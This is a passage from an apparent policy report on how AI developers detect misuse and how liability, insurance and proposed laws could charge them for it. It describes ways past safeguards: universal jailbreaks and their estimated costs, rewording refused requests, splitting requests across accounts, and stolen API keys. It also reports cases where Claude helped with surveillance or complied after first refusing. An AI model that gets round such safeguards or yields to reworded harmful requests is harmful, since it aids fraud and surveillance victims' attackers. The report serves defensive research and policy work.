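Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. A customer who asks for a copy of one bank's login page may be a web designer, but one who asks for copies of 30 banks' pages, and then for text messages about blocked accounts, probably isn't. Flagging misuse at the right time is difficult because the early steps of a crime can look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes harmful tasks split into separate parts. Different monitors flagged 75 to 93 per cent of these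 tasks at some point, but only 17 to 50 per cent at a moment that the benchmark counted as correct. The lower figures somewhat understate the monitors' usefulness, since nearly all the early flags fell on preparation for the harm, which an investigator would want to know about.

For the most sensitive capabilities, a developer can also ask customers to prove who they are and why they need access. This would reduce over-blocking, because a security company could use a model to look for weaknesses in software while unverified users could not. There is little public evidence on how much misuse such checks prevent, and criminals try to get around them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes groups that sought restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

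Human investigators handle the remaining cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what a customer was doing, ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the classifiers.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The best public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues began with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. They then used an AI model to generate example conversations of both kinds and trained the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

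The researchers ran two main tests, on different versions of the system. In one, they offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they tested also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

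The other test used a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, and the attacks came from an automated collection. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. Computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a figure based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The researchers had not shown that a single system could both withstand months of attacks by people, as the other version had, and be practical to run, as this one was.

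A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came much closer. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless out of context. A lightweight screen checks every exchange first and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the screen is a simple formula that reuses calculations the main model has already made, so it adds almost no compute.

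| System | Added computing (previous generation = 100) | High-risk breaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Same, in two stages | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A high-risk break is a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The final version's rate is based on a single break in about 198,000 attempts, so that version may be no stronger than the two above it. The fall in cost is much clearer. If the previous generation needed about as much extra computing as the 2025 system, the final version adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model.

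Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Developers can buy some improvement directly. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false positives. How quickly the returns diminish is uncertain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that the avoidable cost of accidents is proportional to 1 ÷ n^β, where n is the number of safety training examples and β measures how easily the model learns. If β were 0.5, halving that cost would take four times as many examples, and halving it again would take 16 times the original number. But Anthropic's largest gains in 2026 came from better design, which reduced both costs and breaks. A developer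 can pay for research into better designs, though it can't know in advance what the research will find.

### How much developers differ

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has examined, but some took far more work than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares attempts to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one.

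The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort and resources companies put into their defences, and to which products they choose to protect most strongly. The models' capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

The research group FAR.AI found even larger gaps in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran the same automated attacks on four developers' models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Developers have released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

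FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, and that other developers already use these defences in their products. This is the clearest evidence that some developers could detect much more misuse if they spent more. The gap between developers resembles the hundredfold differences in spam between internet providers of similar size. It suggests that a negligence rule could achieve a lot, because a court would only have to ask why a company lacked protection that its rivals had. Strict liability would improve on negligence mainly among the leading developers, who would have to invent their next improvement.

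Even the leaders' spending has only delayed attackers. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI also based its prices on an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could find many more ways past the safeguards. A $14,000 cost would deter a lone swindler but not the gang that took €36 million from Fideuram, and either could use the $58 model instead.

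Protection also varies by subject. The institute's testers usually found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. They suggest that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to block. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but every day millions of people write invoices and security staff look for software flaws. Anthropic's published results all concern weapons, so they are a poor guide to how well the same methods would catch fraud.

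### The arithmetic of rare misuse

As with card fraud, even a good classifier produces mainly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer handles a billion exchanges and one in a million is harmful, which makes 1,000. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest. The share of alerts that are real is

(p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is its rate of false positives. The classifier produces 950 true alerts and about 500,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 530 is real. Catching every harmful exchange would add just 50 true alerts, whereas halving the rate of false positives would remove 250,000 false ones.

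The damage these errors do depends on how the developer responds to an alert. If it refuses to answer, honest customers are wrongly refused once in every 2,000 requests. Most would tolerate that, but the refusals could still cost more than they save. In the earlier over-blocking example, each legitimate answer was worth $50 to society and each misuse cost $10,000. At those values, the classifier would block $25 million worth of answers to prevent $9.5 million of harm. It would be worth using only if the average misuse cost more than about $26,000. An attack with a chemical weapon surely would, but most scams would not. Customers who can reword a request and try again lose less, so the true threshold may be lower.

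If the developer instead has staff read every alert, at $5 each, it spends $2.5 million to find 950 real cases, or about $2,600 per case. A developer that had to pay for all the losses would do this if the average loss were above $2,600, but one that had to pay for a fifth of them would do it only above $13,000. Below those figures, it would need a cheaper way to sort the alerts.

A second stage does much of this sorting, and Anthropic's rate of 0.05 per cent already depends on one. In a month's trial on real traffic, its first stage sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second, which would be 55 million in this example. At most one in 55,000 of those would be harmful. The second stage would cut the 55 million to about 500,000.

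Account history can reduce the number much further. Suppose the billion exchanges come from 10 million accounts with 100 exchanges each, and 50 of those accounts make 20 harmful requests each. If false alerts fall at random, a legitimate account has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting three or more. A developer that investigates every account with at least three alerts would examine about 250 accounts, 50 of which would be misusing the model.

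| What the developer examines | Real misuse | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the first stage flags | Up to 1,000 exchanges | 55 million exchanges |
| Everything the second stage flags | 950 exchanges | 500,000 exchanges |
| Accounts with three or more alerts, if false alerts are random | 50 accounts | 200 accounts |
| Accounts with three or more alerts, if false alerts cluster | 50 accounts | 9,000 accounts |

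The last row is probably more realistic. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers produced more false positives on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would trigger them repeatedly. If a tenth of the false alerts come from 10,000 such customers, as in that row, an investigator would have to clear 180 honest accounts for each guilty one.

Criminals can also spread their requests over many accounts. If each harmful request came from a different account, none of their accounts would reach three alerts. The developer would have to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar wording. More money would help by paying for investigators and for software that compares accounts. Apart from Anthropic's 5.5 and 0.05 per cent, the figures in these examples are invented.

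### What developers catch, and how late

Developers' own reports show that they find serious misuse, often after it has done harm. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It says it banned more accounts in total but included only the cases with enough detail to study. The number of bans alone doesn't show what share of hackers the company caught.

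Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the most notable cases of the previous eight months. In one, criminals with suspected links to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole a customer's API key, a code that lets software use Claude at the customer's expense. They used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and broke into a French retail chain. In another, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month-long hacking operation and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

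One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a ban after three weeks can protect the gang's later targets but not the early ones. More investigators would have shortened the delay if an alert was already waiting in a queue, but not if the hackers' activity had never set one off. Stolen keys make it more likely that no alert was set off, because the hackers' activity appears under an honest customer's identity, mixed in with that customer's normal traffic.

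Other cases show the limits of judging requests one by one. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude had refused the operators' explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but it often helped when they asked for surveillance software. A market researcher could also ask for code to collect social media posts. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to help a user suppress complaints, then helped when the user asked again. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions.

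Bans also can't undo what a customer has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic closed the account, the system was running on the agency's own computers with other AI models, and the ban did not affect it. Anthropic would have had to detect the misuse during development, when the requests looked more like ordinary software engineering.

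Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. This may mean that the safeguards work, that hackers found the company's less protected models good enough, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

### Why developers already pay for detection

Anthropic built these classifiers and hired these investigators without having to compensate victims, so developers have other reasons to detect and prevent misuse. A company whose model helped with a massacre would suffer terrible publicity and could expect strict new laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year. Most of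 these measures were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to require some of them by law.

Some misuse also hurts the developer or its customers directly. Criminals who steal API keys charge their attacks to a paying customer, who can complain about the bill or leave. Anthropic's report treats distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers, as misuse alongside fraud and hacking. Developers would look for this kind of copying even without a liability law.

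Demand from business customers also gives developers a reason to make models safe, but a weaker one than it appears. Tsoy models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the developer $6 million and save the firms $10 million, and the developer could collect half of that saving through higher fees. The developer would get back only $5 million, so it would not make the improvement, even though it and the firms together would gain $4 million.

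In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increase investment, but very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market. Making the developer liable for accidents leads to similar results, presumably because the developer and the firms can bargain over who finally bears the cost. That finding may not apply to misuse. A pensioner who loses money to a scam does not negotiate the price of the model, so neither the developer nor the firms gain by protecting them. Tsoy's model also covers routine errors rather than catastrophes.

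Developers therefore probably have the least motive to detect ordinary fraud against strangers. Each loss is too small to make headlines, the victim isn't a customer, and the criminal pays for a subscription like anyone else. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects fits this pattern. But fraud is also harder to recognise, so weaker protection against it does not prove that developers neglect it because other people bear the losses.

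### Learning what became of an answer

A bank soon finds out when its fraud score was wrong, because customers like Maria usually dispute a fraudulent charge within weeks.

AI developers seldom learn how their models' answers are used. If a criminal uses a model to write a message impersonating a supplier, the victim reports it to a bank or the police, not to the developer. Honest customers who are wrongly refused do complain to the developer, so it learns about false positives much sooner than about the misuse it missed. This may push it to make its classifiers too lenient.

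Checking a random sample of conversations would hardly help. In the example of a billion exchanges, the classifier misses 50 harmful ones. Staff would have to read about 20 million unflagged exchanges to expect to find one of them, and they might not recognise it as harmful.

Developers make up for this with artificial examples, paid attackers and tips from outside. These can show whether a classifier stops the attacks someone has thought of, but not how much criminals stole with the model's help. Public data don't show this either. Bengio and colleagues say criminal use of AI is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

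A developer in this position doesn't know the shape of its own loss curve, so it would struggle to decide how much to spend even if it had to pay for every loss. If banks and the police passed on the messages, voice recordings and dates that victims give them, the developer could learn more by searching its logs for matches. Liability might encourage this exchange. The developer would also learn from a claim for damages that a particular answer had led to a loss. Shops get similar information from chargebacks, but the card network sends each chargeback to the right shop automatically, whereas a fraud victim would first have to find out which company's model the criminal had used.

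## Tracing a misuse loss to a developer and charging for it

A card network can charge a fraud loss back to the right shop because every payment carries codes for the card, the bank and the merchant, and because the parties have all accepted the network's rules about who pays. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud usually has no record that identifies the developer and no agreement that makes the developer pay. The law would have to provide substitutes for both before anyone could charge developers for misuse in the same way.

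### One fraud, from prompt to payment

Suppose a criminal buys a batch of stolen emails, which show that Elena's building firm owes a roofing supplier $80,000.

1. The criminal runs an open-weights model on a home computer to find the unpaid invoice among thousands of emails. No developer has any record of this.
2. The criminal pays a reseller for cheap access to a hosted model and asks it for an email saying that the supplier has changed banks. The request reaches the developer through the reseller's account, mixed with those of thousands of other people.
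3. The criminal uses a third company's software to clone the supplier's voice from a promotional video.
4. Elena calls the number in the email to check, recognises the voice and transfers the money. An hour later it has left the account.

Elena has an email, a telephone number and the details of an empty bank account. She may never learn that the criminal used AI. Even if she suspects it, she can't tell which model wrote the email, because many models could produce the same three sentences and the criminal may have edited them. American courts let people sue an unknown defendant and demand company records that might identify him, but Elena would have to guess which companies to ask.

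If Elena guesses correctly and a developer finds the request in its logs, the developer can reply that the reseller broke its terms, that the email alone would not have fooled her, and that the criminal could have written it without help. The last argument is strong for a three-sentence email about a bank account, but much weaker for the cloned voice, because few criminals can imitate a particular stranger. The voice-cloning company is therefore her best defendant, if she can find it. Some voice companies can recognise their own software's output, but she would need a recording of the call.

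The victim therefore has to identify the AI model, find the request, prove that it made a difference and persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty. With an independent 60 per cent chance at each stage, she would succeed 13 per cent of the time. Her claim would be worth about $10,400, probably less than the lawsuit would cost, so she would be unlikely to sue. If most victims faced such odds, a developer would spend nothing on detection under the earlier model's assumptions.

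Hacking is often easier to trace. A coding agent leaves a long log of commands, which investigators can compare with the records on the victim's computers. Gambit found the Aur0ra gang's sessions on a server the gang had left open, and Anthropic itself connected the ShinyHunters break-ins to Claude. But an agent may run on another company's model, so identifying the agent from a log does not always settle who should pay.

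When nobody can identify which company caused a harm, courts have occasionally divided the damages among the companies that might have. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Nobody could tell which company had made which pills, so California's supreme court let the women claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule for AI developers would bring fraud victims some money but would do little to improve detection. If a developer with 30 per cent of the market prevented $10 million of fraud, it would save $3 million and its competitors would save $7 million. The rule would also charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. That was less of a problem with DES because the pills were all alike, whereas some models are far easier to misuse than others.

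It would be better to create the missing record. Banks already collect scam messages from customers who want refunds. They could pass these to a central body, which would ask developers to search their logs for matches without revealing honest customers' conversations. This might work for long or unusual messages and for cloned voices. It would do little for a routine invoice, because the text would match thousands of innocent requests.

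### Crimes by other people and purely financial losses

Even a victim with perfect records would face two obstacles in American negligence law. The first is that a company is often not responsible for a crime someone else chose to commit with its product. After terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a fertiliser bomb in 1993, the building's owner sued fertiliser manufacturers for not making their product harder to turn into an explosive. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, finding that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent such misuse and that the bombers' acts were the legal cause of the damage.

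A court can still hold a defendant liable when the danger of a crime is what made its conduct careless. In 1970 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. held a landlord responsible for an attack on a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security lapse. AI developers are more like this landlord than like the fertiliser manufacturers, since they know criminals use their models and publish reports on how. But unlike the landlord, an AI developer normally has no contract with the victim.

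Victims would also struggle to show that a developer aided the criminal. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the Islamic State off services open to everyone. The case concerned a federal terrorism law, but the court relied on general principles of aiding and abetting.

The other obstacle, which Choi describes, is the rule against claims for purely economic loss. Courts worry that financial losses can spread almost without limit, as when one gas leak keeps customers away from every shop in a town. The rule has also blocked claims over card fraud. After thieves stole card data from the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, Sovereign Bank had to refund customers and replace their cards, and it sued BJ's for negligence. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2008 because the bank's losses were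 purely economic, but it let Sovereign pursue a contract claim, based on Visa's rules, against the bank that handled BJ's payments.

Pennsylvania's supreme court has since narrowed the rule that the appeals court applied. Still, the case suggests that card losses fall on the responsible party mainly because of the networks' contracts, not because courts are good at shifting such losses. Elena has no such contract and has lost only money, so her claim would be weaker than that of a patient injured because hackers shut down a hospital's computers.

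### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

The best-known lawsuits against chatbot makers concern harm to the chatbot's own user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. A case filed that December also concerns harm to someone other than the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Nobody had to work out which model was involved, because the son had posted videos of the conversations online, which fraudsters rarely do.

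Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI, following a lawsuit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups. A state can often penalise a company for misleading the public without connecting each loss to a particular conversation, which avoids much of Elena's problem. But the company can reduce this liability by promising less as well as by improving detection.

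Section 230 could end some of these cases before a court considers the evidence. It protects a developer only for information that somebody else provided, and anyone who helped to create or develop the information counts as a provider. A developer could argue that the criminal who typed the request created the scam email. The victim could answer that the model generated every sentence, so the developer was at least partly responsible. The developer's argument is stronger when the model only translates a message that the criminal wrote. Victims may also avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design, such as a voice cloner that doesn't require the speaker's consent.

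The Trump administration wants to rely on this unsettled law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI policy lead David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it is unclear whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. A developer deciding how much to spend on detection can therefore only guess how much it would have to pay for misuse losses.

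### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects. It also makes claims easier to prove by letting courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer does not owe less because a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the harm.

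These rules would solve several of Elena's problems if they covered her loss, but they don't cover money sent to a fraudster. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that they don't use for work. If AI-written malware destroyed someone's family photographs, they could try to claim, but they would have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Even the best-defended models can be jailbroken, so a court would have to decide whether a weakness that all models share is a defect.

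The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Proposals in Congress

American legislators have proposed several ways to make developers pay, and most of them would not help fraud victims.

The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when the systems cause harm (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a page by the law firm Leake & Andersson, lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing. A legal alert on Mondaq says that calling AI a product would block arguments based on Section 230. The sponsors talk mainly about consumers and their children, not about strangers whom a user attacks. A stranger could perhaps sue,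 but Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a requirement that the developer's lack of reasonable care be "a proximate cause" of the harm, which would bring back the dispute over the fertiliser bomb.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill, but had not published its text by mid-September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats, which would usually involve a person misusing a model, so the requirement would probably cover that kind of misuse. It would not cover ordinary scams.

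Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). It describes a negligence rule, under which a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) instead describes liability for reckless design, which would be harder to prove. The senators were responding to agents that had attacked computers without orders, but Hawley also wants hacking penalties for people who use an agent to commit crimes. The developer's duty, as 葉 describes it, seems to apply in both cases. The bill would not cover a criminal who only asks a chatbot for a scam email.

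The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, is the most relevant to people like Elena because it would make suing easier for third parties. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it covers harm caused by developers' agents, while Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* refers more broadly to people harmed by AI systems. If the bill covers only agents, it might help victims of automated hacks but not victims of voice cloning.

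| Proposal | When the developer pays | Misuse by users? | Ordinary scams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Its product was defective or it was careless | Possibly | Possibly |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Not yet public | Probably, if catastrophic | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking | Apparently, if the user hacks with an agent | No |
| CLAIM Act draft | Its agent, or perhaps any AI system, caused harm | Unclear | Unclear |

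A broader draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, released in March 2026, would require developers and the companies that deploy their models to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg. Fraud is foreseeable, so this duty could cover scams if Congress adopted it and courts read it broadly.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing on rogue agents that state tort law could adapt to AI. But criminal hacking law often requires proving intent, which is hard when an agent acted without orders. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers for losses from agents' cyberattacks, with strict liability for death and serious physical injury. Strict liability would then cover the harms for which courts already find it easiest to award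 damages, while most financial losses would fall under a weaker rule.

### When the developer cannot pay

A victim who wins a case may still collect little if the developer can't pay. This matters least when a large developer owes a share of the losses from ordinary fraud. It matters more for catastrophes, and for small companies whose products can be used to steal large sums. For example, a voice-cloning start-up with $5 million in assets could not repay the €36 million missing from Fideuram.

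Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that firms whose assets are smaller than the losses they could cause take too little care and buy too little insurance. Suppose a company has $30 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 million loss. Without insurance, it expects to lose $300,000, because it can never pay more than it has. Full insurance would cost at least $1 million, and at least $700,000 of that would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims, so the company has no reason to buy it.

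A law could make the insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes. Whether this improved detection would depend on what the insurer could observe. Suppose a better monitoring system costs $400,000 and halves the chance of the loss:

| Company's position | What the monitoring system saves it | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $150,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium follows the risk | $500,000 | Yes |
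| Full cover, insurer can't judge the system | $0 | No |

In the last row, the victims are better protected than before, but the company has even less reason to prevent misuse. Economists call this effect of insurance "moral hazard".

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to overcome moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Insurers can set premiums by risk, leave part of each loss with the policyholder, inspect safeguards, or refuse cover. They can also fund safety research that benefits all their policyholders. But some have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to improve safety most where a disaster would harm outsiders, because a firm's own customers put little pressure on it to prevent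 such harm. Trout sees much less potential for improvement with minor losses. That suggests compulsory insurance could help more with AI-assisted attacks on power grids than with scams.

Trout proposes that a few leading developers insure one another against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A single insurer would learn from every member's incidents, and no member could switch to a less demanding one. The law would bar a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

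Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, American insurers gained access to standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is small compared with the losses from a serious cyberattack.

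### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the history of cyber insurance to argue against this approach in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Insurers that paid for hacking losses had a strong incentive to make their customers more secure, but for years they relied on short questionnaires and had little reliable data on which measures prevented losses. An insurer that demanded more could lose the customer to a competitor.

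Liability also made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods had found earlier that lawyers often took charge of investigations after a break-in and discouraged written reports, because victims might obtain them in court. As a result, insurers learned less about what had gone wrong. This supports Ramakrishnan's warning about AI developers.

Cyber insurers did become effective once they had a specific security measure to demand and large losses to justify it. When ransomware claims rose steeply around 2020, they raised prices and began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could start with better measurements, since FAR.AI can already estimate what it costs to break a model's safeguards. But those tests cover jailbreaks on known subjects, and an insurer would still know little about how much fraud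 passes through a model unnoticed.

### Sharing the cost between developer and deployer

Many people use a model through a product that another company, the deployer, has built on it. A liability law must therefore specify whether the developer or the deployer pays for a misuse loss. Tsoy shows that moving the cost between them may achieve very little.

In the model, each deployer wants a certain level of safety and adds whatever the developer has not provided. Suppose that level is 100 units and the developer provides 60, so each deployer adds 40. If a rule makes the developer provide 80, each deployer adds only 20 and the products are no safer. The rule increases safety only if it requires more than 100. A lower requirement could still save money, because the developer's improvement serves every deployer.

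Tsoy then moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the new cost, and neither safety spending nor anyone's profit changes. This result assumes that the developer and deployer can bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the price. A developer could probably bargain this way with an airline that uses its model, but not with a reseller that hides who its customers are.

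Misuse differs because usually neither company pays the victims now. Charging either of them would create a new cost instead of moving an old one. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest in safety then depends on

(highest price a customer would pay − costs that safety work cannot reduce) × costs that it can reduce

Suppose the part in brackets is 50 cents per use and preventable accidents cost 2 cents, so the incentive is 50 × 2 = 100. If a new liability adds 2 cents of preventable losses and 5 cents of unpreventable ones, the incentive rises to 45 × 4 = 180. If it instead adds 0.1 cents of preventable losses and 10 cents of unpreventable ones, the incentive falls to 40 × 2.1 = 84, because the firms do less business and so gain less from making it safer.

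These numbers only illustrate how liability for misuse might work. Help with weapons probably resembles the first case, because developers know how to block much of it. Help writing a polite email about a change of bank may be closer to the second.

### What each design rewards

Poor tracing affects some liability rules much more than others. The table below uses the earlier model of detection spending, in which misuse costs $100 million a year if the developer spends nothing on detection. Every row except the first assumes that victims can trace 30 per cent of the losses to the developer.

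| Design | Detection spending (millions) | Loss that remains (millions) | Total cost to society (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every loss traced | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Strict liability | 8 | 67 | 75 |
| Developer pays half of each traced loss | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Negligence, with a standard that costs 25 | 25 | 29 | 54 |
| Safe harbour, with a checklist that costs 10 | 10 | 61 | 71 |
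| Compensation fund with a flat levy | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Strict liability gives developers a reason to find new detection methods, but also to make losses harder to trace. Courts could make up for the untraced losses by multiplying damages, but only if they knew how many there were.

A negligence rule does surprisingly well in the table. A developer that ignores the standard would do best to spend 8 million on detection and expect to pay 20 million in damages, for a total of 28 million. Meeting the standard costs only 25 million, so the developer complies. But if the court demanded 32 million of spending, the ideal amount if tracing were perfect, the developer would ignore the standard and spend 8 million. So when tracing is poor, a stricter standard can lead to less detection. A regulator that fined developers for missing the standard would avoid this problem because it would not have to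 wait for a victim with proof.

The standard also needs to define good detection. It could set a minimum cost for an outside team to break the safeguards, a deadline for investigating reports from banks, and a period for keeping logs. As with the chip-card rules, developers would know in advance what to do but would gain nothing by doing more. Somebody would therefore have to raise the standard as methods improved.

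Sharing and capping the loss would extend the British refund rule to AI. The victim's bank would pay the refund and collect part of it from the developer. Banks see thousands of frauds, so they could recognise patterns that Elena could not. A statute could give them a right to payment without a contract or proof of carelessness. A cap would make the losses easier to insure, but if it were $100,000 per claim, the developer would have no more reason to stop a $36 million theft than a $100,000 one. Losses would also have to be as easy to trace as bank transfers. The design might suit voice cloning if companies had to mark their output in a way that remained detectable over the telephone.

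A safe harbour gives developers a reason to do whatever the auditor checks. A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers that publish a model card (a description of what a model can do and how it performs) and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. It covers only use by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, and it would reward documentation rather than detection. The protection need not be absolute. Under S. 5051, a Senate bill on AI agents that act for consumers, certification would create a presumption of compliance that others could challenge, according to the law firm DWT (2026). If a similar presumption applied to misuse, a victim could challenge it by showing that a certified developer had ignored repeated warnings.

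A compensation fund would help victims most, because they would have to prove only that they had lost money to AI-assisted crime, not whose model the criminal used. The United States compensates people for vaccine injuries in roughly this way, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. But careful and careless developers would pay the same under a flat levy, so it would give them no reason to improve detection. A levy that varied with test results would be better. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 1 per cent, or $200 million, and would pay half as much if outside attackers could not break its safeguards within a fixed budget. Passing the test would save it $100 million a year, even if nobody ever traced a fraud to its model. Because the developer would be working to pass the test, the testers would have to keep changing their attacks and include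 the scams that banks were currently seeing.

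## Open-weight models, whose developer cannot see the use

The criminal who robbed Elena began by searching stolen emails with an open-weights model on a home computer. No amount of liability could have enabled the model's developer to notice the search, because the developer had no contact with the model after publishing it. Liability can still affect what such a developer does before release.

### What disappears after the download

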